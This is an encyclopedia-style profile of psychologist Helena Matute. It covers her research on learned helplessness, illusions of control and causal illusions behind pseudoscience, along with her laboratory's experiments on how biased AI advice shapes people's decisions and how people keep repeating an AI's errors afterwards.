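# Helena Matute: experimental psychologist and commentator on artificial intelligence

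## Training and early research on learning

Helena Matute is a Spanish experimental psychologist who studies how people learn what causes what, and why they often see a cause where there is none. She is a professor at the University of Deusto in Bilbao, where she directs the Experimental Psychology Laboratory (Labpsico). Universities invite her to lecture on artificial intelligence because the laboratory has also run experiments on how bad advice from a computer system affects people's decisions.

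### Doctorate, posts and laboratory

Matute wrote her doctoral thesis at the Universidad de Deusto under Luis de Nicolás and presented it in 1989. It examined how people react to events they cannot control, a subject she pursued for most of the following decade. She now holds the chair of cognitive experimental psychology in Deusto's Faculty of Health Sciences, and the university lists her as principal investigator of the Labpsico research group. She has been a visiting researcher at the universities of Minnesota, Ghent, Sydney and Queensland, according to a biography from the Universidad de Burgos. *Influencia de la IA en las decisiones humanas* (2024), a lecture announcement from the Universidad Complutense de Madrid, credits her with more than 100 articles in international journals and six books.

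The doctoral theses Matute has supervised broadly reflect the laboratory's changing interests. In 1998 Francisco Arcediano wrote about competition between stimuli in learning. Miguel Ángel Vadillo's 2005 thesis was about how the type of question an experimenter asks bears on theories of causal learning, and in 2017 Marcos Díaz Lago looked for ways to reduce causal illusions. In 2021 Ujué Agudo wrote about how algorithms influence human decisions. The method has changed less, and most participants are university students working at a computer, as Matute explained in *To combat false convictions, it is essential to foster scientific thought*, an interview with Zientzia.eus at the laboratory. The group has also written software for running learning experiments over the web, and in 2007 it published a study of the illusion of control in internet users and college students.

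### Contingency and ΔP

Nearly all of this research relies on one quantity. Contingency is the degree to which an outcome depends on a possible cause, and psychologists usually measure it with ΔP ("delta P"), the probability of the outcome with the cause minus its probability without the cause:

ΔP = P(outcome | cause) − P(outcome | no cause)

Take 100 patients with the same illness, 80 of whom try a remedy.

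| | Recovered | Did not recover | Total | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the remedy | 64 | 16 | 80 | 80% |
| Did not take the remedy | 16 | 4 | 20 | 80% |

Here ΔP = 64/80 − 16/20 = 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, so the remedy made no difference. If only 8 of the 20 untreated patients had recovered, ΔP would be 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, and there would be some reason to think the remedy worked. A negative value means the outcome is less likely when the supposed cause is present.

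A ΔP of zero is harder to notice in daily life than in a table. A doctor who met these patients one at a time would remember 64 people who took the remedy and got better, against 16 who got better without it. Judging the remedy's effect requires the bottom row, the patients who did not take it, but this row has the fewest cases and people rarely look for them. In the Zientzia.eus interview, Matute gave the example of someone who takes a pill, feels better the next day and credits the pill, without asking whether the improvement would have come anyway. If all 100 patients had taken the remedy, nobody could calculate ΔP, because there would be no recovery rate without the remedy to subtract.

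The possible cause can also be a person's own action, such as pressing a key. People have an illusion of control when they believe that pressing the key produces an outcome that occurs independently of it. Matute studied this form of the error first.

### Helplessness or superstition

When Matute began her doctorate, psychology had two well-established but contradictory accounts of how people and animals respond to important events they cannot control. In 1948 B. F. Skinner gave pigeons food at regular intervals regardless of what they did. Each bird came to repeat a movement of its own as if it brought the food, which Skinner called superstition. From 1967 Martin Seligman and his colleagues reported nearly the opposite, first in dogs, which became passive after events they could not control. According to the theory of learned helplessness, the animals had learned that nothing they did mattered.

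In terms of ΔP, a helpless subject has correctly learned that the contingency is zero, while a superstitious subject has not. In *Indefensión aprendida y conducta supersticiosa* ("Learned Helplessness and Superstitious Behaviour"), Matute (1989) pointed out that researchers of both effects claimed to have replicated their result many times, in animals and in people, after what looked like the same treatment. No decisive experiment had settled the matter. Research on superstition had faded around 1970, when cognitive psychology displaced behaviourism and research on helplessness replaced research on superstition.

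Matute suspected that superstition might do people some good. Her examples included a footballer who insists on playing in his lucky green socks and a villager whose rituals bring neither rain nor a cure for a sick child. Recognising that nothing works could leave the villager worse off than continuing the rituals, so superstition might be a defence against depression. She confined the argument to situations that nobody can control. Where an effective response exists, a superstition may stop a person from learning it.

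She tested the two accounts with what helplessness researchers call the triadic design. One group can stop an unpleasant noise by finding the right response. A "yoked" group hears the same pattern of noise, but nothing its members do affects it. A control group skips this treatment. Everyone then attempts a different task that can be solved, and helplessness theory predicts that the yoked participants will do worst because they have learned from the noise that effort is useless.

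The thesis experiment involved 112 Deusto students, in groups of 14, and each session lasted 45 minutes to an hour. A computer emitted unpleasant beeps, and the students had to work out how to stop them. They then tried to solve anagrams while the program recorded how quickly and how often they succeeded. Matute gave every group the same mix of depressed, anxious and unaffected students because earlier research suggested that depressed people were better at noticing a lack of control. She predicted that the yoked students would develop superstitious responses, believe they had some control, and then solve the anagrams as well as students who had been able to stop the noise. She expected helplessness only in students who failed at the noise task or who received a signal that relief was not available.

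She also distinguished three kinds of control that earlier experimenters had tended to confuse: the control the experimenter programs into the task, the control a participant actually exercises, and the control the participant perceives. In the escape condition, the experimenter programs full control into the task, but a student who never finds the right response exercises none. If that student reports having no control, an experimenter who compares the report with the programmed level will wrongly count it as an error.

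Matute's first publications, in 1991 and 1992, were mostly on machine learning, but from 1993 she published journal articles on learned helplessness. *Learned Helplessness and Superstitious Behavior as Opposite Effects of Uncontrollable Reinforcement* (Matute, 1994) compared the two predictions, beginning with Hiroto and Seligman's 1975 version of the triadic design, in which a noise task is followed by a mental problem. A year later she wrote that people under the conditions supposed to produce helplessness had instead shown superstitious behaviour and an illusion of control.

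That left open whether the result depended on the procedure. In *Human Reactions to Uncontrollable Outcomes*, Matute (1995) reported three further experiments with uncontrollable noise, using two different tasks. She varied how often participants got relief (75% or 25% of trials) and whether it came at random or in the last trials. All three experiments produced superstitious behaviour and illusions of control. The 25% condition is probably the strongest evidence, since people whose efforts seem to fail three times out of four have good reason to give up.

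In 1995 Matute disputed the generality of learned helplessness, arguing that lack of control is not enough by itself to make people give up. Her experiments do not disprove learned helplessness altogether. The noise they used was a laboratory nuisance, far less serious than bereavement or chronic illness, and it sometimes stopped. Her thesis had allowed for helplessness after outright failure.

### Trying to get an outcome and trying to understand it

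In many other experiments, people had correctly judged that an outcome did not depend on what they did. In *Illusion of Control*, published in *Psychological Science*, Matute (1996) attributed the conflicting results to the instructions participants received. Experimenters who found accurate judgments had usually asked people to analyse the relation between response and outcome, while those who found illusions of control had told people to obtain the outcome, which is closer to what people do outside a laboratory.

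Matute compared the effects of two sets of instructions in an experiment where outcomes occurred independently of all participants' responses. She told the "naturalistic" group to obtain the outcome, and the "analytic" group to behave scientifically and find out how much control was possible. The naturalistic group responded at almost every opportunity and developed a strong illusion of control. The analytic group responded at about half of the opportunities and judged their control accurately.

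The calculation of ΔP shows why the rate of responding could matter so much. Suppose that an outcome occurs on 80% of trials whatever anyone does. A person who responds on 95 trials out of 100 will see the outcome follow the response about 76 times, but will have only five trials without a response for comparison. A person who responds on 50 trials will see about 40 outcomes with the response and 40 without it, so the two rates are plainly equal. Matute concluded that the illusion was a side effect of trying hard, because people who respond constantly never learn that the outcome would have occurred just as often if they had done nothing.

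Pressing the key every time is a sensible way to get relief if pressing it does no harm and might help, but it is a bad way to find out whether the key works. Matute and three colleagues later named this trade-off in the title of a conference paper, *Either Greedy or Well Informed*, which the Universidad de Deusto lists for 2007.

Reed (2015), a psychologist at Swansea University, noted that the participants in Matute's 1996 study gave higher causal ratings when the outcome occurred more often, even though it did not depend on their responses. Someone who calculated ΔP would give a rating of zero however often the outcome occurred. Reed observed that the finding is at odds with a straightforward reading of many theories of judgment.

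However, the instructions changed what participants wanted as well as how often they responded, so wanting the outcome might have inflated their judgments regardless of how often they responded. Matute wrote cautiously that the illusion "appears to be" a collateral effect of the tendency to respond. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to fix the rate of responding without changing the goal.

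The behavioural explanation gave her a new way to think about depression, which had been one of the variables in the thesis. Depressed people are more likely to notice that an outcome does not depend on them. In the Zientzia.eus interview, Matute proposed that this is because they tend to be passive, so they more often see the outcome occur when they have done nothing. This explanation is simpler than supposing that they interpret evidence more soberly.

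### Blocking in rats and people

Participants in the experiments on control judged only one possible cause, their own response. Outside the laboratory, several possible causes usually occur together, and what a person believes about one affects what they learn about the others. Psychologists call this cue competition, and the standard example is blocking. If someone who already knows that prawns give them a rash eats prawns in a new sauce and gets the rash, they learn little about the sauce, because the prawns already explain the rash. Leon Kamin demonstrated this effect, known as forward blocking, in animals in the 1960s.

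Backward blocking reverses the order. The person eats prawns and sauce together, gets the rash and suspects both. Later they eat prawns alone, get the rash again, and stop suspecting the sauce, although they have learned nothing new about it. By the mid-1990s several researchers had found backward blocking in people's causal judgments, while experiments on animal conditioning had failed to find it. One possible explanation was that human causal judgment and animal conditioning are fundamentally different processes. That would have been a problem for Matute, who hoped to explain human errors through ordinary learning.

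Matute and the learning researcher Ralph Miller offered another explanation in *Biological significance in forward and backward blocking* (1996). Experiments with animals used food, water or electric shock, whereas experiments with people typically used written descriptions of an imaginary patient's allergies, which have no consequences for the reader. Miller and Matute suspected that cues resist competition when they are biologically significant, meaning that they make the animal respond, either naturally, as pain or a very loud noise does, or because the animal has learned to associate them with such an event.

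To test this, they had to give rats a task as dull as the ones people were given. They played two moderate sounds together, followed by a third harmless sound, and then played one of the pair alone, again followed by the third. They paired the third sound with a mild shock only after that, so that the rats would have a reason to show what they had learned. The rats showed backward blocking under these conditions.

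*Biological Significance as a Determinant of Cue Competition* (Denniston, Miller and Matute, 1996) addressed the possibility that this roundabout procedure had produced the effect by itself. The researchers kept the procedure but varied the loudness of the paired sounds, playing them at 10 decibels above the background for some rats and 30 for others. They trained 60 rats in five groups of 12, with a flashing light in place of the third sound. They measured fear by how long a thirsty rat took to complete five seconds of drinking while the target sound played, since a frightened rat stops drinking. Rats in the blocking group were less frightened of the target than their controls when the sounds were moderate, but there was no reliable difference when the sounds were loud.

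Another experiment, with 72 rats, used only moderate sounds. Before the blocking phases, every group received the same number of shocks, which came just after the stand-in outcome for some rats and just after an irrelevant stimulus for the others. Backward blocking disappeared when the stand-in outcome already signalled shock before the blocking phases. When the experimenters paired the stand-in outcome with shock only after those phases, the effect returned in both of the comparisons that tested it. Loudness and early pairing with shock are quite different ways of making a cue matter to the animal, but they led to the same result, so loudness itself is unlikely to be the explanation.

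Denniston and colleagues concluded that the apparent difference between species came from the choice of stimuli. They were less sure why significant cues should be protected from competition, but they suggested an evolutionary explanation in which competition between cues spares an animal from overload, while a signal of food or danger is too important to discard in that way. Their conclusion about people was also an inference, because the new evidence came entirely from rats. Showing that people behave the same way would require experiments whose outcomes matter to the participants. Matute and Arcediano were already studying conditioning in people, and in 1997 they and Miller published a paper on blocking in human Pavlovian conditioning.

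## Causal illusions, pseudoscience and public recognition

The illusion of control that Matute studied in the 1990s is one kind of causal illusion, the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. Her later experiments usually involve a fictitious medicine that does nothing, because she thinks the same error helps to explain why people trust homeopathy and other treatments that do not work. In *Illusions of causality at the heart of pseudoscience* (2011), Matute, Yarritu and Vadillo proposed that these illusions come from the normal way the mind connects causes and effects, which would mean that anyone can have them, whatever their intelligence or personality.

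### Why coincidences mislead

In a typical experiment, the participant plays a doctor assessing a new drug. A computer displays the records of 40 or 50 fictitious patients, one at a time, showing whether each patient took the drug and whether they recovered. The participant then rates the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The experimenters set ΔP at zero, so the accurate rating is 0, but people often rate the drug as fairly effective.

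In the previous section's patient table, 64 of the 100 patients took the remedy and got better, although it made no difference. The number of these coincidences depends on how common recovery is and how many people take the remedy, even though ΔP is zero in every case:

| Patients out of 100 who take the remedy and recover | 80 take it | 20 take it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% recover either way | 64 | 16 |
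| 20% recover either way | 16 | 4 |

Fernando Blanco, Matute and Miguel Ángel Vadillo tested these four combinations in 2013. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015), a review of two decades of the group's experiments, reports that the illusion was strongest when both the supposed cause and the outcome were frequent. People tend to give extra weight to cases in which the two occur together, and these cases are the majority when both are frequent.

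Matute told Zientzia.eus that the frequency of the outcome is the stronger of the two influences. It may also explain why people use useless treatments for some illnesses more than others. Back pain often goes away by itself, and Matute and colleagues noted that alternative practitioners provide 40% of primary care for it in the United States. People seldom use alternative medicine for conditions that rarely improve on their own. Other explanations are possible, such as dissatisfaction with conventional treatments for back pain.

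Patients can also overestimate how often they recover. In a 2020 experiment by Blanco, María Manuela Moreno-Fernández and Matute, participants judged from sometimes ambiguous pictures of tissue samples whether each outcome had occurred. Those who more often counted ambiguous pictures as showing the outcome had stronger causal illusions. A patient who counts every slightly better morning as an improvement might make the same mistake.

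### Never seeing what happens without the remedy

People decide how often they take a remedy, but they can't change how often an illness clears up on its own. Someone who takes a pill every two hours has little chance to find out how they would feel without it.

In a 2014 experiment, Blanco, Itxaso Barberia and Matute let participants decide whether to give each patient a drug that had no effect on recovery. The drug always caused side effects for one group of participants and never did for the other. Participants whose drug had no side effects gave it more often and came to believe more strongly that it worked. Matute and colleagues described a vicious circle in which people use a treatment more because they think it works, and think it works because they use it more. Homeopathic pills fit this pattern well because they usually have no side effects to discourage their use.

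Matute's 1996 study had left open whether people overrate their control because they act so often or because they want the outcome. Ion Yarritu, Matute and Vadillo separated the two explanations in 2014. They paired each participant who treated patients with another who only watched the same sequence of treatments and recoveries, and the two groups developed similar illusions. In a second experiment, they limited how often some participants could treat patients by giving them a small supply of the drug, while others got a large one. Half the participants tried to heal patients while the other half watched on a duplicate screen in the next cubicle. The frequency of treatment affected judgments more than personal involvement did. This supports Matute's original explanation, although involvement may sometimes have an effect of its own, according to the 2015 review.

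In 2011, Matute and colleagues tested whether supplying the missing information would weaken the illusion. They showed people testimony from fictitious patients who had felt better after a quack treatment. The illusion was weaker when participants also saw testimony from people who had felt better without the treatment. It was also weaker when the experimenters asked whether the treatment had caused the recovery instead of how effective it was. ΔP predicts the first result, but the second is harder to explain with ΔP because rewording a question adds no evidence about the treatment.

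The advice to act less often can backfire when the outcome is unpleasant. People who think row 13 is unlucky already avoid it, so they rarely see that nothing special happens there. In a 2014 experiment with unwanted outcomes, the illusion grew stronger when Matute and Blanco asked participants to act less often and told them about other possible causes. The 2015 review therefore recommends that superstitious people choose row 13 more often.

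### When a false belief hides an effective treatment

In her thesis, Matute suggested that superstition might protect people from depression when they can do nothing about their situation. *The dark side of cognitive illusions* (Yarritu, Matute and Luque, 2015) examined how such beliefs might also do harm. Research on blocking suggests that people who already believe a useless remedy works will learn less about an effective one taken with it. People often combine the two, assuming the useless remedy is harmless.

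The researchers randomly divided 147 university students into two groups. In the first phase, each student saw 100 patients, 70% of whom recovered whether or not they took medicine A. In the high-illusion group, 80% of the patients took the medicine, compared with 20% in the low-illusion group. As expected, the high-illusion group rated the useless medicine more effective, giving it 65 out of 100, compared with 48 in the low-illusion group.

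Both groups then saw the same 100 new patients. Half took medicine A together with a new medicine, B, and 90% of these recovered. The other half took nothing, and 70% recovered. ΔP for the combination was therefore 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, all of it due to medicine B, since medicine A did nothing. The high-illusion group rated medicine B at 67, and the low-illusion group rated it at 74.

The difference was small. Group membership accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings, the result only just reached statistical significance, and both groups thought medicine B worked. Yarritu and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the strong illusion had lowered one group's rating or the weak illusion had raised the other's. A third group that had learned nothing about medicine A would have helped to distinguish the two. They suggested that a similar process may contribute to the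 rejection of vaccines, but a seven-point difference between groups of students is weak evidence for that.

### Teaching people to look for the missing cases

The laboratory then tried to teach people to avoid the error. Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, tested an 80-minute lesson on teenagers at a summer camp on technology and robotics. The instructors first attached a small piece of ordinary ferrite to each student's wrist and falsely said that it was a new material that improved physical and mental performance. The students solved mazes only while wearing it, so they could not compare their performance without it. They also did strength and balance exercises, always first without the ferrite and then with it, so practice alone could improve their second attempt.

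The instructors then explained why a recovery rate means little without a comparison, and asked the students what was wrong with the ferrite tests. Afterwards, they revealed that the product was a fake. The idea was that people accept that others are biased but rarely see their own bias, so they pay more attention after being fooled.

Thirty-one students took the usual medical task after the lesson. The control group took it before the lesson, and the researchers had data for 29 of its members. Each student decided whether to treat each of 40 patients with a drug that did nothing, and did the same with a drug that worked, in either order.

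| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated with the useless drug | 75% | 56% |
| Rating of the useless drug (0–100) | 62 | 31 |
| Rating of the effective drug (0–100) | 70 | 72 |

The last row shows that students still recognised the drug that worked, even though having just been fooled might have made them distrust everything. They improved partly because they treated fewer patients and so saw more untreated ones, but the lesson also lowered their ratings by more than this change explained.

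However, the test closely resembled the lesson and came straight after it. In *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* (2018), Barberia, Tubau and colleagues tried a lesson that did not teach students how to identify causes. They gave psychology undergraduates in Barcelona a fake personality test that produced the same flattering description for everyone, and the students rated the description's accuracy at about 80 out of 100. The students also tried to discover the rule behind the number sequence 2-4-6. People usually guess something like "add two" and test only sequences that fit, so they miss the real rule, which is any increasing sequence. The instructors explained both errors and advised students to look for evidence against their first idea.

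Of the 106 students, the 47 who took the medical task after the lesson showed weaker illusions than the 59 who took it before. They also gave the drug to fewer patients, which seems to account for their weaker illusions. But their overall score on a questionnaire about paranormal beliefs was practically the same (2.26 against 2.33 on a scale from 1 to 7). Only belief in precognition was lower, and the instructors had used horoscopes as an example in class. Students apparently applied the general advice more readily to a new task than to their existing beliefs.

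Neither experiment tested whether the benefit lasted. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (2024) tested a lesson of this kind on high school students and found long-term effects.

### Learning, reasoning or answering

Researchers agree that frequent coincidences strengthen the illusion, but they disagree about why. The illusion may come from the way people and animals learn associations. Alternatively, people may learn the facts well enough but combine them badly, or the illusion may arise when someone asks them for a judgment.

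The best-known associative theory is the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972. On each trial, the strength of the link between a cause and an outcome (V) changes according to how surprising the outcome is:

change in V = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is what happened (usually 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not), ΣV is how strongly everything present already predicted the outcome, and α and β determine the speed of learning. The model also treats the background, which is present on every trial, as a possible cause.

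Matute and colleagues ran a simulation with β at 0.8 and α at 0.3 for the drug and 0.1 for the background. The first patient who takes the drug and recovers raises the drug's strength from 0 to 0.3 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.24, and the background's to 0.08. Patients who recover without the drug strengthen only the background, which leaves less of the recovery to attribute to the drug. The drug's strength eventually falls close to zero, but this takes longest when both treatment and recovery are common. The model produces a temporary illusion without wishful thinking, through the same competition between causes that produces blocking.

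If this is right, the illusion should disappear once people have seen enough cases. Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2023), in *Recent advances in the study of the illusion of causality*, found little support for that prediction. A 2011 experiment was consistent with it, but a 2019 experiment with very long training was not, and in a 2021 study the same three researchers found that the length of training made no difference.

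The main alternative is that people track all four kinds of case but give too much weight to those where the cause and the outcome occur together. This fits the results, but largely because researchers can adjust the four weights to fit almost any results. The associative model can also produce a lasting illusion if people learn more from cases where the cause is present than from cases where it is absent. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues concluded that this assumption makes the two explanations almost identical, and that neither is clearly better.

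Evidence, including the 2011 finding on question wording, also suggests that the way people answer matters. Some researchers found that the biases appear in certain measures and not in others, and proposed that two processes are involved. Vadillo, Blanco and colleagues (2016) reviewed the evidence for this in *Single- and Dual-Process Models of Biased Contingency Detection*. A related theory, which Matute's former collaborators Ralph Miller and James Denniston helped develop, is that people learn simple pairings and compare them only when they have to respond. Vadillo and Barberia (2018) simulated this theory in *A comparator-hypothesis account of biased contingency detection* and found that it fitted earlier results about as well as the Rescorla–Wagner model.

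However, Vadillo, Matute and others reported evidence of the illusion in the Implicit Association Test in a 2013 paper listed by the Universidad de Deusto. Researchers use this test to infer associations from how quickly people sort words or pictures, without asking them for a judgment. The finding therefore suggests that the illusion is not only a product of the question.

More recent work from the laboratory gives reasoning and prior beliefs a larger role in causal illusions. In 2018 Blanco, Braulio Gómez-Fortes and Matute showed people identical evidence that a political party's measures had no effect on the economy. Both left-wing and right-wing participants had a stronger illusion of an effect when the party shared their political leaning. Later, Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute looked for a link between thinking style and causal illusions. They found none at first, because some participants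 had introduced the supposed cause on every trial. When they controlled the evidence everyone saw, people who preferred intuitive thinking had stronger illusions and open-minded thinkers had weaker ones.

Associative learning is therefore probably only part of the explanation. It accounts well for the effects of frequent causes and outcomes, but not for why people who see the same cases reach different conclusions.

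### From fictitious drugs to real treatments

Participants in these experiments play doctors treating a fictitious disease and lose nothing by being wrong, so the relevance of the results to real health choices has to be judged mainly from studies that compare people's illusions in the laboratory with their beliefs outside it. Torres, Barberia and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2020) asked 225 people to judge whether a herbal infusion relieved headaches. The infusion made no difference, and people who believed more in pseudoscience had a stronger illusion that it worked. *The contingency illusion bias as a potential driver of science denial* (2020) reported a similar association with the rejection of science, and *Reducing the causal illusion* (2025) cites several studies that connect the illusion with the use of unproven medicines.

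These are correlations, and beliefs may well affect the illusion too. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues described a 2023 study in which people who trusted alternative medicine developed stronger illusions about a fictitious alternative product. The Barcelona lesson also weakened the illusion without much effect on paranormal beliefs, which suggests that other things help sustain those beliefs. Participants see dozens of cases in one sitting, whereas real patients judge a treatment over weeks or months, with advice from doctors and relatives.

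The experiments are most useful for predicting that an ineffective treatment will seem to work when people take it often for a complaint that usually gets better anyway. They are much less useful for predicting whether a particular patient will refuse an effective treatment.

### Book, prizes and academies

Matute wrote about pseudoscience, a subject that interested people outside psychology. Her book *Nuestra mente nos engaña* (2018) ("Our Mind Deceives Us") uses her own stories and descriptions of experiments to explain cognitive biases, superstition and memory to general readers. It appeared in a collection on neuroscience and psychology from the newspaper *El País*, and the Shackleton Books version had reached its third edition by September 2024. In the Zientzia.eus interview, she argued for teaching people to question claims, including the common defence that a treatment "works for me",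 rather than blaming them for false beliefs.

When the Universidad Complutense de Madrid announced her lecture of 27 September 2024, it credited her with two popular science awards, the Prisma and Jot Down prizes. By then she had also been president of the Spanish Society for Experimental Psychology and a member of the scientific council of FECYT, the Spanish Foundation for Science and Technology. She was a full member of Jakiunde, the Basque academy of sciences, arts and letters, and an *académica electa* of the Spanish Academy of Psychology, which had elected her but not yet formally admitted her.

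## From machine learning to experiments on AI's influence

Before her journal articles on helplessness and superstition, Matute published on machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from examples instead of receiving it from a programmer. In 1991 she and Eugenio Alberdi gave a paper to the Spanish Association for Artificial Intelligence on learning from a series of examples when some information is unreliable. In 1992 they simulated data on how pigeons learn concepts and, with S. Rementería, wrote a chapter on using psychology's theories of association to assign weights during learning. The rule in one such theory, the Rescorla–Wagner model, closely resembles the way many learning programs adjust their weights.

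Matute returned to the connection in 2004 with an article on what natural learning can offer artificial learning. She also wrote about the people who use new technology. Her 2003 book dealt with myths about the psychology of the internet, and *Psicología de las nuevas tecnologías* ("Psychology of New Technologies"), which she and Miguel Ángel Vadillo published in 2012, covered topics from internet addiction to living with robots. In 2021, according to the Universidad de Deusto, she and two colleagues published a study of possible gender bias in automated job alerts in Spain. Most of the laboratory's research on AI, however, examines how a system's advice affects the person who receives it.

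### Advice on candidates and dates

Ujué Agudo, who combined her doctorate with a job at the Pamplona company Biko, began this work with Matute. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (2021), Agudo and Matute asked whether an algorithm could sway people's choice of whom to vote for or date. People might instead show their independence by resisting the advice. The researchers compared explicit recommendations with covert ones, which steer a choice without announcing it.

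In four experiments, they found that algorithms could persuade people, and that which style worked better depended on whether the decision was political or romantic. Since open recommendations can work too, telling people that an algorithm is advising them would not be enough to remove its influence.

The researchers invented both the candidates and the algorithm, so any influence came from what participants believed about the advice. But a choice between strangers is probably easier to sway than a vote in a real election, where people already have loyalties.

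The article belongs to a larger project. In the doctoral thesis *La influencia de los algoritmos en las decisiones y juicios humanos*, Agudo Díaz (2021) reported nine experiments, six on recommendations and three on what people think algorithms can do. Two of those three were about art, and people undervalued the work when they knew an AI had made it. The same person might therefore accept an algorithm's advice about a candidate and still undervalue its art.

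### Repeating an AI system's mistake

Lucía Vicente, another of Matute's doctoral students, studied how AI advice affects people after it stops. Her thesis, *Herencia del sesgo* ("Inheritance of Bias"; Vicente Holgado, 2024), gives the example of a system that scores intensive-care patients' risk of death and wrongly treats ethnicity as a predictor. A clinician who trusts the scores might learn the same pattern and keep applying it after the hospital withdraws the system.

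Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this possibility with a much simpler task. Participants looked at images of tissue samples and decided whether each patient had the fictitious Lindsay Syndrome. Each image was a grid of 2,500 dark pink and light yellow cells. For half the participants, a majority of dark cells meant the patient had the disease, and for the other half a majority of light cells did. Everyone first practised on 12 images and had to get at least five of the last six right.

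The main task had 60 images, with between 20% and 80% dark cells. For the assisted group, a simulated AI system placed a "positive" or "negative" label above each image. The labels were right for 50 images and always wrong for the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The researchers call an AI biased when its recommendations are systematically wrong, whether or not they involve prejudice. None of the wrong labels appeared in the first ten images, so participants had time to start trusting the system's labels.

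In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, the assisted group misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten images, compared with 0.7 for a control group that worked without labels. The images were therefore fairly easy, and the labels caused most of the assisted group's errors. The assisted group's results varied a lot (the standard deviation was 3.2), so many people probably rarely followed the wrong labels, while a smaller number usually did.

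The second experiment added the test of inheritance. After the same 60 images, 199 online volunteers classified 25 more, none of them labelled. In the third, 197 volunteers classified 40 images with the AI and 40 without it. Half started with the AI and half without, because Vicente and Matute expected practising alone first to protect people from the wrong labels. The table shows how often each group misclassified the images with 40% dark cells.

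| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then unaided | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: unaided throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then unaided | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: unaided, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In Experiment 2 the assisted group's error rate halved when the labels disappeared, but it was still more than three times the control group's. In Experiment 3 the rate barely fell. Practising first without the AI did not protect people either, since those who had made very few errors by themselves followed the wrong labels as often as everyone else once the AI was on. Noticing the errors did not prevent this, as 81% of the participants in Experiment 3 said they had detected mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

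Vicente and Matute use the term "inheritance of AI bias" for when people repeat an AI system's systematic error after they have stopped using the system. They also included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer and had never been labelled by the AI. In Experiment 2, people who had used the AI classified on average 2.9 of the five in the direction of its error, compared with 2.2 in the control group. In Experiment 3, the averages were 3.7 for people who had already used the AI and 2.7 for those who had not.

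There are two possible explanations. People who had relied on the labels may have needed time to start examining the images carefully again, or they may have learned a new and incorrect rule from the AI. Vicente and Matute thought that the lack of improvement in Experiment 3 and the results for the ambiguous images suggested that people had learned an incorrect rule. The fall in Experiment 2 is harder to interpret, and both processes may have contributed. Wrong labels were also more common in Experiment 3 (a quarter of the total) than in Experiment 2 (a sixth), which may have made the incorrect rule easier to learn.

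### From volunteers to clinicians

The participants were students and online volunteers who had learned the diagnostic rule minutes earlier. A doctor has years of training and can consult the patient's history or a colleague. Vicente and Matute replied that they had simplified the task on purpose. Using a fictitious disease kept prior expertise from affecting the results, and a clear rule let them attribute the errors to the AI. The design is a good test of whether inheritance can happen, but it cannot show how often it happens to trained clinicians.

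Vicente and Matute cite a 2022 study by Adam and colleagues in which biased recommendations changed how both experts and non-experts responded to mental health emergencies, but the participants could see the advice while deciding. A 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues suggests more directly that experts can learn from an AI system. A group of clinicians repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions for a kidney condition in children, and their own decisions changed without their intending it. Kwong and colleagues believed that the clinicians had intuitively picked up the model's criteria, which would be harmful only if the criteria were wrong.

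The delay between phases was also very short. Vicente and Matute wrote that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their participants moved from one phase to the next within a single task. In two later experiments with nearly the same design, the whole task took about 13 or 14 minutes. These results don't show whether the error would last until the next day or persist after a single correction from a supervisor.

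It is unclear whether the effect depends on the labels coming from an AI, because no group in the 2023 experiments received the same labels from a person. Someone trained by a colleague who always misread the same images might well have made the same mistakes. Vicente and Matute suggested that trust in AI contributes, because in the first two experiments people who made more errors also rated the AI as more helpful and accurate. But they collected these ratings after the task, so following the AI may have raised the ratings. The correlation also disappeared in Experiment 3.

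Other research suggests that AI may be especially effective at teaching people its errors. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) found that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased, across several kinds of algorithm and task. They noted that AI judgments tend to be less noisy than human ones and that people may perceive them differently. A consistent error should be easier to learn than an occasional one. Logg and colleagues (2019) also found that people relied more on advice from an algorithm than from other people when estimating, for example, a stranger's weight, although other studies have found that people sometimes prefer a human expert.

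If people turned out to inherit a system's errors through ordinary learning, that would fit with Matute's earlier work, which explains causal illusions as a result of normal learning. The practical problem would remain, because many people can use the same system and learn the same error from it. Agudo's thesis recounts how the researcher Joy Buolamwini, who is Black, found that a robot in Georgia could not recognise her face, and later that another robot in Hong Kong could not either. Both robots used the same facial recognition algorithm.

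The same researchers have found the basic result again in later experiments. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, a collaboration with researchers in Milan, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) studied medical training. The AI-assisted group made more errors where the AI's advice was systematically wrong, both with the advice and afterwards. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) moved the AI's error to the images with 60% dark cells. In the last of three experiments, people who had used the AI without any warning misclassified 24% of these images unaided, compared with 6% for people who had never used it, so the effect does not depend on one type of image. Glickman and Sharot's results independently support the general idea, but they used different tasks and did not repeat this experiment.

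### Judging before or after the AI

The inherited error matters partly because institutions rely on people to catch an AI system's mistakes. They often keep a human in the loop, who reviews the system's recommendation or makes the final decision with its support. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment first and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend.

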